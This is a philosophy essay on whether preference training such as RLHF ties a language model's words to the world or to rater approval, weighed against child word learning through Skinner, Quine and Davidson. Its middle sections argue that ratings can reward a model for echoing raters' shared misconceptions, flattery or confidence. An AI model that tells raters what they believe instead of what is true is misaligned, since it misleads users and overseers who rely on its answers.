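# Do children learn words from approval too? Social feedback, truth and language models

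## The objection that ratings teach approval and not truth

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies turn these models into chatbots in several stages, and in one of the later stages people compare the model's answers and record which they prefer. Philosophers disagree about whether training on these ratings helps connect the model's words to the things they are about. Some think it does, because raters tend to prefer true answers. Others make the approval objection, which is that the training ties the words to what raters endorse and not to how things are. One answer, the parity reply, is that children also learn words from adults who approve and correct, and a child's word "dog" is still about dogs. Judging that reply takes some philosophy of language, some child psychology, and a clear understanding of the training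 and the objection.

### How preference training works

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides chatbot training into two stages. In pretraining, developers run a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, over trillions of words of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further, first on prompts paired with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked.

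The work with ranked responses is preference training: adjusting a language model so that it gives more of the answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe in outline. Raters see different answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, while a penalty keeps it from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. In symbols, the adjustment maximises

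average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the current model, π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far apart their answer probabilities lie, and β sets the size of the penalty. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

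The formula has no term for whether y is true. Truth can affect the result of this stage only through r, a prediction of what raters will prefer. Raters may well prefer an answer because it is true, and developers can instruct them to. The dispute is about whether that is enough.

### Referential grounding and selected functions

The worry that a machine's symbols might not be about anything is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more characters, and the learner never connects any of them to a horse or a river. A model that has only processed text seems to be in the same position, except that it computes with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of characters.

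Referential grounding would get a system out of that circle. It is whatever makes a word or internal state be about a thing in the world, independently of how an onlooker interprets it. Ants might by chance trace the word "Paris" in the sand, and a passer-by could read it, but the trail would not be about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding from four other relations that researchers also call grounding, such as linking a word to a stored image, to other words or to a database entry. Each of these links one representation to another and doesn't explain how any representation comes to be about the world, so they deny that a camera or a robot body would be enough to provide referential grounding.

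Their two conditions for referential grounding come from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on what it is for. The first condition is that the state must carry information about the thing through a causal chain, which may be long, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough for representation, because a representation can be mistaken in a way that smoke cannot. The second condition therefore requires the state to have a selected function, which is what the state is for, as determined by the past effects that led evolution, learning or training to keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually understand a thing's function as what it was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process.

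The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is the function and the sound is a by-product, even though the two have always occurred together. The same reasoning explains how states that carry information can be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because they were retained for doing so. They misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

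### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in April 2023, and the journal version came out in February 2026. The paper concludes that language models can meet both conditions on text alone.

They find the causal condition fairly easy to meet. People who see and handle things wrote the training text, so those things affected what the text says. The connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and they can think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it. The condition on function is harder to meet, because success during pretraining means predicting the right token, and that standard seems to concern only text.

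Their main answer is an argument from post-training. In their toy case, developers collect pairs of answers, judges rank each pair solely by which answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and the developers train the model on these rankings with DPO. Suppose an internal state of the model carries information about which of two cities lies further north. That information helps the model produce the answer the judges prefer, so training strengthens the state. Because the state persists for carrying information about the cities, carrying that information becomes its function. If it later contributes to a wrong answer, it has misrepresented the cities, which is a different failure from displeasing a judge.

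The argument does not require the model to be accurate, because a model that often invents facts can still have states whose function is to track the world, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. But the argument depends wholly on the model's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot exactly. Its outputs would be identical, yet on their view none of its states would be about anything, because no process had kept them for their effects.

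Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that it would be odd if preference training made the difference between words that are about something and words that are not, because it is marginal compared with pretraining and is not why the models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being about something are separate matters. Very simple animals have states that are about things in their surroundings, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success. This reply meets the objection but leaves open which standard the training introduces. The toy case stipulates that judges rank by truth, whereas actual judges rank by what they take to be true.

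### The approval objection

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) gives an early version of the worry. It says that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their training data and ratings, and that those people can easily distort those truths. Two texts from 2026 turn the worry into an argument about selected functions.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the teleosemantic account as the test and finds that current models have trouble meeting its condition on selection history. It argues that a pretrained model's internal features represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, the further training that includes preference training, then redirects representation "toward human beliefs", as people express them in text and in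 their annotations of outputs. On this view, the model's states do represent something outside the model, but it is what people think about uranium rather than uranium itself. However, the paper also argues that a system can be competent about worldly matters, and even understand them, without states directed at the world. Ruyant (2025) reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, which argues that a model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed.

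The other text is Cojocariu (2023), *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (the journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026). Cojocariu grants that training a model is a real process of selection and asks what it selects for. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals such as the frog, which eats if its detector responds reliably to flies and goes hungry if it snaps at shadows or pellets. The same world that the frog's states represent also rewards or punishes it. He extends this to human speech with the case of a child who learns "hot" from a burn. A language model's reward, he argues, comes instead from a rater, who reads an output and compares it with her own beliefs. Her judgment enters the model as a single number that makes similar outputs more or less likely. The rater is in touch with the world, and the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection"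 from her.

Cojocariu also holds that grounding is fundamentally a matter of lived experience, which organisms have and text cannot transmit. Many defenders of teleosemantics would reject this claim, since they aim to explain representation without appealing to experience. The point about borrowed selection does not depend on the claim and is the more serious challenge to the argument from post-training.

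### One hundred questions

Suppose raters judge a model's answers to 100 yes/no questions and approve an answer when it agrees with what they believe. They are right about 90 of the questions and share a false belief about each of the other 10.

| How the model answers | Approvals on the 90 questions raters have right | Approvals on the 10 they have wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the true answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
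| Always the raters' answer | 90 | 10 | 100 |

On the 90 questions, the true answer is also the one raters believe, so approval cannot favour one way of answering over the other. We can tell which one the training selects for only from the 10 questions where they differ. On those, the true answer gets no approval, and preference training pushes the model away from it.

A defender of the argument from post-training can reply that raters mostly believe things because they are true. Truth then indirectly explains most of the approval, and the 10 errors are slips in a process that is broadly about the world. Many biological mechanisms keep their functions despite slips. The frog's detector also fires at pellets, and philosophers who take it to represent flies count that as a slip, though others hold that it represents small, dark, moving things in general. But the comparison with the frog works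 against the defender. Flies feed the frog and pellets do not, which is a large part of the case for saying that the detector is for flies. In post-training, when raters believe something false, the benefit comes from matching their belief rather than the truth.

The result depends on the error being shared and predictable. Suppose each rater gets one question in ten wrong, at random. A model that always gives the true answer earns 90 approvals out of 100 on average, and no other policy does better, because a false answer wins approval only one time in ten. Ratings therefore still favour truth when raters are randomly careless, but not when they share a common misconception or are confident and ill-informed about a subject. More careful rating reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the raters look things up and correct six of their ten shared errors, true answers earn 96 approvals,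 while answers that match the raters' verdicts still earn 100.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a related result about pretraining. A model may encode some states of the world separately and merge others. Its encoding allows the lowest possible prediction error exactly when it merges only states that the training contexts never distinguish. The theorem covers next-token prediction and not ratings, but the same reasoning applies to ratings. If truth and belief agree on all 90 questions, a model can do equally well on them without distinguishing the two.

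The example is also limited evidence about what goes on inside a model. A system could score 100 by having internal states that track the facts, plus a record of ten popular errors that overrides them when needed, or by tracking opinion throughout. Telling the two apart would require asking new questions on which truth and opinion diverge, or directly examining the internal states.

A model also learns from text before raters judge its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a second, more tentative argument that pretraining alone can sometimes produce states with the function of tracking something beyond text. Their best case is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained, without raters, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Other researchers found patterns in its internal activity that encode each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty.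 When they altered one of these patterns so that a square changed hands, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this claim to restricted domains with strict rules, and the conference paper's view that pretrained features represent word statistics would be a reason not to extend it to ordinary conversation. Still, if the argument succeeds anywhere, the approval objection applies to only part of what a model has learned. It would apply to even less where developers also train on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

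The two 2026 texts do not depend equally on the 10 questions. If the raters had no false beliefs, both ways of answering would earn 100, and the claim that the states represent belief and not fact would lose its best support. Cojocariu's objection would still stand, because even with perfect raters the model would rely on a connection that belongs to them.

It is less clear how much that complaint should count. In a blog post written after publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on human mediation makes it substantially different from the biological case. Their comparison with people who know of uranium by testimony addresses the causal condition, not the origin of the function. Artefacts are a better precedent. A thermometer gains nothing from being right, and its makers designed it to serve their own needs, yet its function is to indicate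 temperature and it can fail at that. So a function can be real even when somebody else's needs explain it. A critic will answer that a thermometer reading means something only to the people who read it, and the original question was whether the same is true of a language model.

### What causes a word and what makes it correct

Much of the argument conflates what causes a learner to acquire a word with what makes a use of the word correct.

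A student might learn the word "igneous", which describes rock that formed from molten material, by labelling samples and getting ticks from a teacher. If the teacher has mistakenly put a piece of limestone with the igneous samples, the student gets a tick for calling it igneous. The ticks explain why she uses the word as she does, but they don't make the limestone igneous. That depends on how the rock formed, and everyone in the room can be wrong about it. So the word doesn't have to mean "what my teacher approves of" just because approval caused the habit.

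Teleosemantics complicates this, because on that theory the history of learning helps to fix the standard of correctness. An objection about what caused a model's states can then become an objection about their content. But only the effects for which learning kept a state count towards its function. The critic of preference training therefore has to show that ratings shaped the model's states and that agreement with raters, rather than truth, explains why those states survived. The 10 questions support the second claim for subjects on which raters share an error, but they do not establish it for every subject. Other theories look for the standard elsewhere, for instance in how a whole community has used a word over time, and on those theories the ratings may matter little to what the word means.

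Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, adds that a system may have states that are about the world and still be unable to detect and repair a fresh mistake. For example, a calibrated laboratory test can produce the sentence that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, and so can a text-only model, because numbers like that are common in the genre. The sentence has the same truth conditions either way, but the facts constrain it much more strongly in the laboratory, where logs, standards and later checks can expose an error. An audit might still catch the model's mistake afterwards, but no such check helped produce the sentence. Reynolds predicts that feedback from human preferences will improve how well a model's answers suit the conversation before it improves how far the facts can correct them. If he is right, a model could satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions and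 still keep repeating its raters' errors.

The parity reply starts with the first question, about causes. If adult approval helps shape a child's vocabulary, then the fact that approval helps shape a model's vocabulary cannot by itself show that the model's words fail to refer. Whether the reply also answers the more precise objection depends on what determines whether a child uses a word correctly when the adults around her are wrong.

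## The reply that children also learn words by approval

The parity reply is a tu quoque ("you too"), an answer that points to a case the objector already accepts. Its steps are as follows.

1. Adult approval shapes how children come to use many of their words.
2. Those words are about things in the world. A child's "dog" is about dogs.
3. So approval can shape how a speaker uses a word without stopping the word from being about the world.
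4. Critics of preference training infer that a model's words are not about the world from the fact that raters' approval shaped them.
5. That inference fails, unless the critics can add some further fact about models.

Children show that approval in a learner's history does not rule out referential grounding, but they leave open whether any language model has it. Similarly, because tomatoes are nightshades, being a nightshade does not prove that a berry is poisonous, though the berry may still be. A defender of models needs a separate argument that they have referential grounding, such as the one Coelho Mollo and Millière build on selected functions.

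The strength of the reply also depends on how critics state their objection. If they hold that any approval at all stops a word from being about the world, one child who learned one word partly from praise refutes them. Cojocariu's narrower objection concerns a learner whose rewards all come from a rater's verdict. To refute it, a defender would need children who learned words from approval alone and whose words are still about the world, but ordinary children also see, handle and eat the things they name.

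Critics can resist the reply in three ways. They can deny that approval has much to do with how children learn words. They can grant that it does, but look for something relevant that accompanies approval in childhood and is missing from preference training. Or they can accept the parallel and conclude that children's words are not about the world either. That conclusion is consistent, but it undermines their objection to how developers train models, because if nobody's words are about the world, the training is not at fault.

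### Raters and parents in recent work

The five steps are a reconstruction, but their central comparison appears in print. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) describe RLHF as analogous to the feedback people get in conversation, because both bring a learner's language closer to what a community expects. They add that ratings are not fully comparable with the rich social feedback people receive. They want to explain how people learn language and are not arguing about what a model's words refer to.

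Their evidence concerns grammar. They gave two older OpenAI models sentence openings such as "The dog with the cats" and asked for "is" or "are", then compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. People often make mistakes here because the plural "cats" comes just before the verb. Across nine types of sentence, the correlation with people's scores was −0.04 for the model without human feedback and 0.86 for the model with it. The model with feedback was also worse at the task. On sentences like the example, its accuracy was 28 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the other model. The two models may differ in other ways, and the paper says only that feedback is "seemingly" the main difference. If feedback did cause the change, it moved the model towards what people actually say and away from what their own grammar counts as correct, which gives some reason to doubt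 that approval leads to truth.

Xu, Ralston and colleagues simulated a child and a parent in *Wanting to be Understood*. The child was a very small language model already trained to predict parents' speech to infants. Google's Gemini played the parent and scored each of the child's utterances from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, and this score served as the reward. The small model became easier to understand, by Gemini's own scoring, and its utterances came to resemble real children's speech more closely. Its grammar and its grouping of words by meaning did not consistently improve. The two models exchanged only text about imaginary play scenes, so the simulation cannot show how approval might connect a word to a thing, such as a dog or a ball. A defender of the reply has to go back to the behaviourist psychology of the 1950s for an account of that connection.

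### How approval could connect a word to an object

Behaviourists explained what people and animals do by their surroundings and the consequences of their actions, without appeal to inner thoughts. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) extended this approach from laboratory animals to speech. His central idea is reinforcement, a consequence that makes an animal or person more likely to repeat an action. He called a word a "tact", a term meant to suggest contact with the physical world, if a particular kind of object or event makes a speaker likely to say it. The object or event has this effect because other people have regularly reinforced the word in its presence. In his main example, an adult and a child have a red object in front of them. The adult asks its colour, the child says "red", and the adult says "Right!"

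It is important to Skinner's account that approval is a general reward. If a child gets a drink whenever she says "water", she will come to say it when she is thirsty, whether or not there is any water in sight, and a listener will learn more about her than about her surroundings. But approval is welcome whether she is thirsty or not, so the reward for saying "red" depends on the object's colour and little on her needs. For Skinner, then, approval brings the word under the object's control, whereas critics of preference training treat approval as something that comes between words and things.

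A defender of models cannot simply adopt this as a theory of reference, because Skinner thought it misleading to say that a tact refers to or describes its object. He allowed only that the object's presence makes the word more probable. That is not enough for referential grounding, because it doesn't explain how a word could misrepresent its object.

Skinner also explained how approval can distort what people say. An angler overstates the size of his fish because his listeners reward the bigger story. A child who got a penny for saying "I lost my penny" says it again when she has lost nothing. A troubadour starts with real battles, keeps the parts that please his audience, enlarges them, and ends up describing scenes he never saw. Skinner cites an experiment by Greenspoon in which the experimenter showed slight approval whenever a person said a plural noun. The person then used more plural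 nouns, although nothing in the surroundings had made them more appropriate.

Such arrangements tend to break down because listeners act on what they hear. Adults stop handing out pennies, and villagers stop running when the boy cries wolf. Skinner thought a distorted practice was stable only where it makes no practical difference to the listener whether the words match the facts, as in fiction.

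So even on Skinner's account, approval keeps a word connected to its object only if the approver's response depends on the object and someone suffers the consequences of mistakes. Raters who give extra credit for flattery or confidence are doing what the troubadour's audience did. If they never act on the answers they score, approving an error doesn't hurt them, and they have little reason to change. Developers could partly correct this by collecting ratings from people who have tried the advice.

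### The stretching of "reinforcement"

Two years later, the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the whole account in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He observed that Skinner's terms have fairly clear meanings in the laboratory, where the stimulus is a flashing light, the response is a rat's press on a bar, and the reinforcement is a food pellet. The terms lose those meanings when Skinner applies them to conversation. Someone who looks at a painting might say "Dutch", as in Skinner's example, but might equally say "Tilted" or "Clashes with the wallpaper". Skinner can reply that a different property of the painting controlled each remark, but then he is identifying the stimulus after hearing the response, and his theory predicts nothing.

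"Reinforcement" has the same problem. Skinner writes that children who imitate the sound of aeroplanes reinforce themselves, and that a writer's reinforcement may include an effect on readers centuries later. Chomsky concludes that "X is reinforced by Y" has become a cover term for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and so on. If any satisfaction counts as reinforcement, even an imagined one, then the claim that people learn words only through reinforcement explains nothing, because it rules nothing out.

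Chomsky argues that the claim, taken literally, conflicts with the evidence. Once food is placed in a maze, rats that have already explored it without any reward make far fewer errors than rats that have not. Monkeys learn to tell objects apart when their only reward is a 30-second look out of a window. Children of immigrants pick up a second language from other children in the street, and children also learn words from television and from adults' conversation. He thinks it beyond question that children acquire much of their language by casual observation and imitation.

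The modest claim that survives is enough for the first step of the parity reply. Chomsky argues against the view that careful reinforcement is necessary for learning a language. Approval could still shape many words even if children learn many others by watching and listening, and he grants that some families may teach in Skinner's careful way. But his criticism does limit what a defender can count as approval. It has to be something an observer could record, such as a nod, a "yes" or a correction, and not whatever pleasure the child takes in talking. How much approval contributes to a child's vocabulary also matters, and only studies of families can measure it. The less it contributes, the easier it is for a critic to argue that something else connects her words to things.

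### Why the adult must see red

The philosopher W. V. Quine knew of Chomsky's review and still thought Skinner's outline substantially true of a good part of first word learning. *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) describes a baby who happens to babble "Mama" as her mother's face comes near, which delights her mother. If a breeze was blowing at the time, the baby may also be inclined to say "Mama" at the next breeze, but nobody rewards that, so the habit dies out. The baby must already find some things more alike than others. Otherwise, praise for saying "red" in front of a dozen red things would not make her more likely to say it of another red thing than of a blue one.

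Quine uses a broader notion of reward than a defender of the parity reply should. He allows that society's reinforcement may consist only of "corroborative usage", in which other people use the word as the child did and the resemblance is her only reward. But if matching other people's usage counts as approval, then pretraining also involves approval, because a model's prediction succeeds by matching what somebody wrote. Ratings would then be no different from pretraining in this respect. The reply is clearer if approval means a response to what the learner said.

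Quine's more useful contribution is his description of the person who approves. An adult who approves a child's "red" looks at what the child is looking at and sees that it is red, so red light reaches the eyes of both. An adult who approves "ouch", however, has seen a wince or a blow but has not felt the pain. Quine allows that an adult may sometimes approve "red" on indirect evidence, but in the typical lesson both people see the object.

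He then argues that this kind of teaching leads people who perceive things differently to apply words to the same objects. When several people look at a square tile from different positions, each eye receives a differently skewed four-sided image. A child might find it simpler to say "square" only when the image in her own eye was square, but other people would not accept that usage, so she learns to apply the word to the tile's actual shape. A man who cannot tell red from green by colour can still learn to apply "red" to nearly the right things by using brightness, shape and setting, so he calls a lobster red only once it is boiled. Quine compares speakers of a language to bushes that have been trimmed into identical elephants but whose branches are quite different inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* quotes a similar later remark, that we must look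 for evidence in external objects, "out where observers can jointly observe it".

Even so, Quine did not think that this training alone gives a child words for particular objects. At first "mama", "red" and "water" work the same way for her, and she uses each to greet more of something familiar. To speak of an apple, another apple, or the same apple again, she needs "same", "another" and the plural ending. In *The Roots of Reference*, Quine (1973) says that these cannot be learned at the level of simple observation reports, and that the child learns them together from their use in sentences. A language model encounters many sentences, but it lacks the simpler lesson, in which an adult approves "red" when something red is in view.

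### What the shared object does for each side

Quine's account helps the parity reply by showing how approval can carry information about the world. The adult's "yes" depends on the colour, so a child who learns to earn it learns to respond to the colour. A rater who looks up a date before approving an answer passes on information about the date in much the same way. Cojocariu objects that a model borrows its connection to the world from the rater. But the child also learns partly from another person's verdicts, so words learned from verdicts can be about more than the verdicts.

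But Quine's account also shows a difference between the child and the model that helps the critic. In Quine's lesson, red light reaches both the child and the adult, and afterwards a red thing can prompt the word when no adult is in the room. When a rater judges a text-only model's answer about lobsters, the rater and the model share only a text. The rater may have seen a lobster, but she is unlikely to have one in front of her, so her approval is of the indirect kind that Quine treated as an exception. Modée (2000), in *Observation sentences and joint attention*, follows Donald Davidson in arguing that teacher and learner must share the object itself, against what he sees as Quine's reliance on private stimulation. If he is right, the difference is greater still. A model that also received pictures would be closer to the child's position.

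A defender can answer with the colour-blind man, who lacks the usual evidence for "red" and relies on substitutes. Few people would deny that his word is about red things. A model that relies on a written statement that someone has boiled the lobster might be a more extreme case. The critic will point out that the man's clues still come from the lobster, while the model's come from somebody's description of it. That difference is real, but it may only mean that the model is further removed from the lobster. If testimony can connect people to uranium they have never been near, a description can carry information about a lobster.

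An adult can also see red when the object is not red. Under a red lamp, a white ball looks red to adult and child alike, so the adult approves the wrong word. The child's usage is safer because people also see the ball on other occasions, in daylight or from elsewhere. If five people each independently misjudge one tile in ten, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. But a majority does not protect against errors that everyone shares, like those of the raters in the 100 questions. Quine's pull towards objects is therefore a pull towards whatever the approvers' verdicts have in common, whether that is the shape of a tile or a misconception.

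In such cases, seeing the object herself would make the child different from the model only if she could use what she sees to reject the adults' verdict. Quine's description of the training does not explain how she could. A learner who says "white" when everyone around her sees red meets with disapproval. If approval alone shaped her words, she would learn to say "red".

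## Davidson's view that meaning needs a second person and a shared object

Quine's account does not explain how the child under the red lamp could come to think that she and the adult are both wrong about the ball, or why her word is about the ball and not the light that reaches her eye. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Quine influenced deeply, explained both by what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses to it. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a passage in which Davidson insists that triangulation gives words their content, rather than passing on "a meaning already there".

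If Davidson is right, no word would be about anything without other people's responses, so it is a mistake to treat those responses as something that separates words from things. But his view also requires an object that both parties respond to, and a rater and a language model may not have one.

### A child, a teacher and a table

Davidson's main example comes from his essay "The Second Person" (1992), which *Triangulation* (2021), a blog essay, quotes at length. A child babbles, and when she happens to make a sound like "table" near a table, her teacher rewards her. After enough repetitions she says "table" whenever she sees one. This is Skinner's lesson again, but Davidson asks why we should say that she is responding to tables. A chain of causes leads to her word. A carpenter built the table, light bounced off it and struck her retinas, and nerves fired. The pattern at her retinas seems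 a better candidate than the table for what she responds to, because it always produces the word, while the table does so only in good conditions.

Davidson's solution is to bring in the teacher. The child and the teacher both find tables similar to one another, and the teacher also finds the child's utterances of "table" similar. The table is a cause of both the child's speaking and the teacher's nodding, whereas the light reaching each person's eyes plays a part only in that person's own response. If we draw a line from each of them towards what they are responding to, the lines meet at the table, and that is what the child's word is about. For a creature on its own, Davidson writes, "there can be no answer to the question" of what it is responding to. He means that there is no fact to find, not that an observer would be unable to find it.

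The two must also notice each other. The child has to notice that the teacher responds in the same way whenever she does. Both must also naturally group things alike, or the child would use "table" for things that look quite different to the teacher.

The teacher's reward strengthens the child's habit, but it is also a response to the table that the child can observe. Only the observable response matters for triangulation, so a teacher who answered "table" by putting a plate on the table would presumably do as well as one who clapped. Davidson also denies that the child has to end up speaking as others do. He argues that if the world had only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, they could still understand each other. His mother kept a record of how he talked at three, and although his speech matched nobody else's, he and his mother understood each other. His view therefore supports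 the parity reply less than it may seem to, because meaning needs somebody who responds to the speaker and the object and who understands the speaker, but that person doesn't have to approve.

### Two lionesses and a gazelle

Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, separates two problems in the table case. The distance problem is how far along the chain of causes the relevant cause lies, whether at the table or at the retina. The aspect problem is which feature of the thing at that distance is relevant. A table is also a piece of furniture, a brown surface and a four-legged shape, and all of these are present whenever the child says "table". Davidson had both problems in mind when he called the cause of a response "doubly indeterminate" in "The Emergence of Thought".

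Davidson thought even animals could solve the first problem. When two lionesses hunt a gazelle, each watches both the gazelle and the other lioness, and adjusts to what the other does. This is primitive triangulation, and it entitles an observer to say they are responding to the gazelle and not to events in their own eyes. But nothing in the hunt determines whether they take it to be a gazelle, a meal or a fast brown thing. Davidson thought they have no concepts, and so do not take it to be anything.

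Linguistic triangulation requires two creatures who interpret each other's words about what is in front of them. A child moves to it gradually from the nonlinguistic kind. At first, Davidson says, she merely discovers "the magical power of making sounds adults find appropriate", and does not distinguish what people believe from what is true. Approval is therefore a preliminary stage in his account, and a learner who stopped there would not yet mean anything by the sounds she made.

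### How a learner gets the idea of a mistake

She still lacks the idea that a response can be wrong. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that a creature must have this idea to have beliefs, and must have language to get the idea.

Davidson begins with a dog that chases a cat and barks up a tree the cat didn't climb, which happens to be the oldest tree in sight. He finds no way to tell whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. A belief about a tree depends on many others, such as that trees grow and that they burn, and nothing shows that the dog has those. He then considers a man who believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If the man is surprised, and not merely startled, he notices that what he believed was false. Davidson concludes that anyone with beliefs must have the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a world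 that may differ from what they believe.

Davidson's last step is to claim that only language can supply this idea. To understand what somebody tells me, I have to think of us as sharing a world that either of us could be wrong about. Davidson admits he cannot prove that language is the only source, and offers an analogy with surveying instead. Two surveyors who stand 10 metres apart, and who both see a tree at 45 degrees to the line between them, can work out that it stands 5 metres from that line. A single observer who could not move would know only the tree's direction. In the same way, he suggests, a creature with only its own point of view could not form the idea of how things are apart from how they seem.

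Davidson takes a firmer position in his later essays. In "Epistemology Externalized" (1991), quoted in Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), he says that it is not enough for one creature to observe another, and that only communication can provide the concept of objectivity. "The Emergence of Thought" explains how the idea of error might arise. Once a child has learned to expect a table when her teacher says "table", the expectation will sometimes fail. If her teacher says "table" in a dim room and she finds a crate with a cloth over it, she has a use for the thought that somebody has made a mistake.

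Davidson's view includes a truth norm, a standard by which a statement can be wrong even if everyone present accepts it. He says that objectivity comes from other people because dealing with them involves dealing with the world, not because whatever people agree on must be true. In Verheggen's version, speakers settle together what would make a use of a word correct, but they don't decide when the world meets that condition. If a child and an adult gave "red" its meaning by using it in daylight, they are both wrong if they call the white ball under the lamp "red", however warmly the adult approves.

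Davidson also held that remarks that are reliably prompted by plain features of the surroundings must mostly be true, because those features give the remarks their meaning. On this view, people cannot be wrong most of the time when they call something "red" or a "table". But the argument does not obviously rule out the ten false beliefs that raters shared in the earlier example, since people can share a misconception about medicine or history without any such feature in view.

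### Why two people might succeed where one fails

Davidson said little about how his two tasks, settling what a word is about and supplying the idea of error, are connected. Many readers, including Jason Bridges and Peter Pagin, have treated them as independent. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, argues that speakers can only accomplish them together.

Verheggen's argument depends on the aspect problem. Any two things that cause a child to say "table" have endless properties in common, so the causes alone cannot determine which similarity matters. The speaker has to help determine this by treating some causes as alike and others as different. Her sorting gives the word a meaning only if she can sort wrongly, which requires a difference between what seems similar to her and what is similar. Verheggen argues that someone who had always lived alone could not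 draw that distinction, because she alone would decide any dispute with herself. Two people who talk about a table in front of them can disagree and then settle the matter in a way that doesn't depend on either person's word.

This makes the distance problem less important. Unlike Davidson, Verheggen thinks it is not really a problem, since we can rightly describe even a solitary animal as responding to things around it. She also rejects the view, which she attributes to the philosopher Saul Kripke, that agreement with a community is the basis for calling a use of a word correct. She thinks two people are enough, and that they may use different words.

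### Objections to triangulation

Ludwig doubts that a second creature helps to single out a cause. Suppose two people watch the television news and both gasp at pictures of a flood. The light from the screen caused both gasps, but so did the signal, the events in the studio and the flood. We cannot fix this by choosing the nearest shared cause, because that is the screen, and they are gasping at the flood. In the table case, the carpenter's work is also a cause of both the child's word and the teacher's nod.

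Davidson answers that people naturally class tables together and do not naturally class together the events that led to them. Ludwig objects that this is a fact about human minds, whereas Davidson had set out to show how public facts that presuppose no minds could determine what a creature thinks. Davidson's answer also assumes that the other creature finds the same things similar, which may be false of animals with very different senses. *Triangulation* adds that if the way two people naturally class things can settle what they mean, it is unclear why the way one person does so cannot.

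Verheggen accepts that nobody can describe triangulation without attributing meanings to the speakers. This leads to the charge that the argument is circular. Two people cannot disagree about a table until they mean something by their words, so triangulation in language seems to presuppose the meaning that it should explain. She concedes the circularity but denies that it is vicious, because Davidson was stating a necessary condition for meaning, not explaining how meaning arises. This defence is fair. Nobody can be married unless somebody else is married to them, which is true and informative even though neither spouse is married first. But a necessary condition does not explain how a child gets from babbling to talking, so it cannot serve as a theory of learning for the parity reply.

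Ludwig's other main objection is that one creature's viewpoints at different times could replace the viewpoints of two people in Davidson's account. A woman sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer and finds a small withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs to keep them consistent. If she has the concept of belief, she can conclude that her earlier belief was false.

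Verheggen replies that the woman would still have the only say about what counts as settling the question. She also asks where a lifelong solitary would have got the idea that anything beyond her own judgments determines whether they are correct. The reply seems to me too strong, because the woman did not choose to see a tree, and what she saw went against what she expected. Two people who settle a dispute by walking up the hill rely on the same kind of evidence. Verheggen can still say that Ludwig describes someone who already has concepts such as "man" and "tree", and that he needs to explain how a solitary creature acquired them. In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig asks why, if one creature alone cannot have thoughts, putting it beside another should help. Verheggen answers by granting thoughts to both the solitary creature and the pair, but she thinks only the pair could have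 the idea of objectivity.

The argument also seems to require too much of infants. Children usually don't pass the standard tests of understanding false belief until about four, years after they start talking. If having any belief requires the concept of belief, a two-year-old who asks for her cup doesn't believe that she has a cup. In *Davidson's Transcendental Externalism* (2006), Bridges traces the problem to an assumption about animal life without language that he thinks Davidson wasn't entitled to make.

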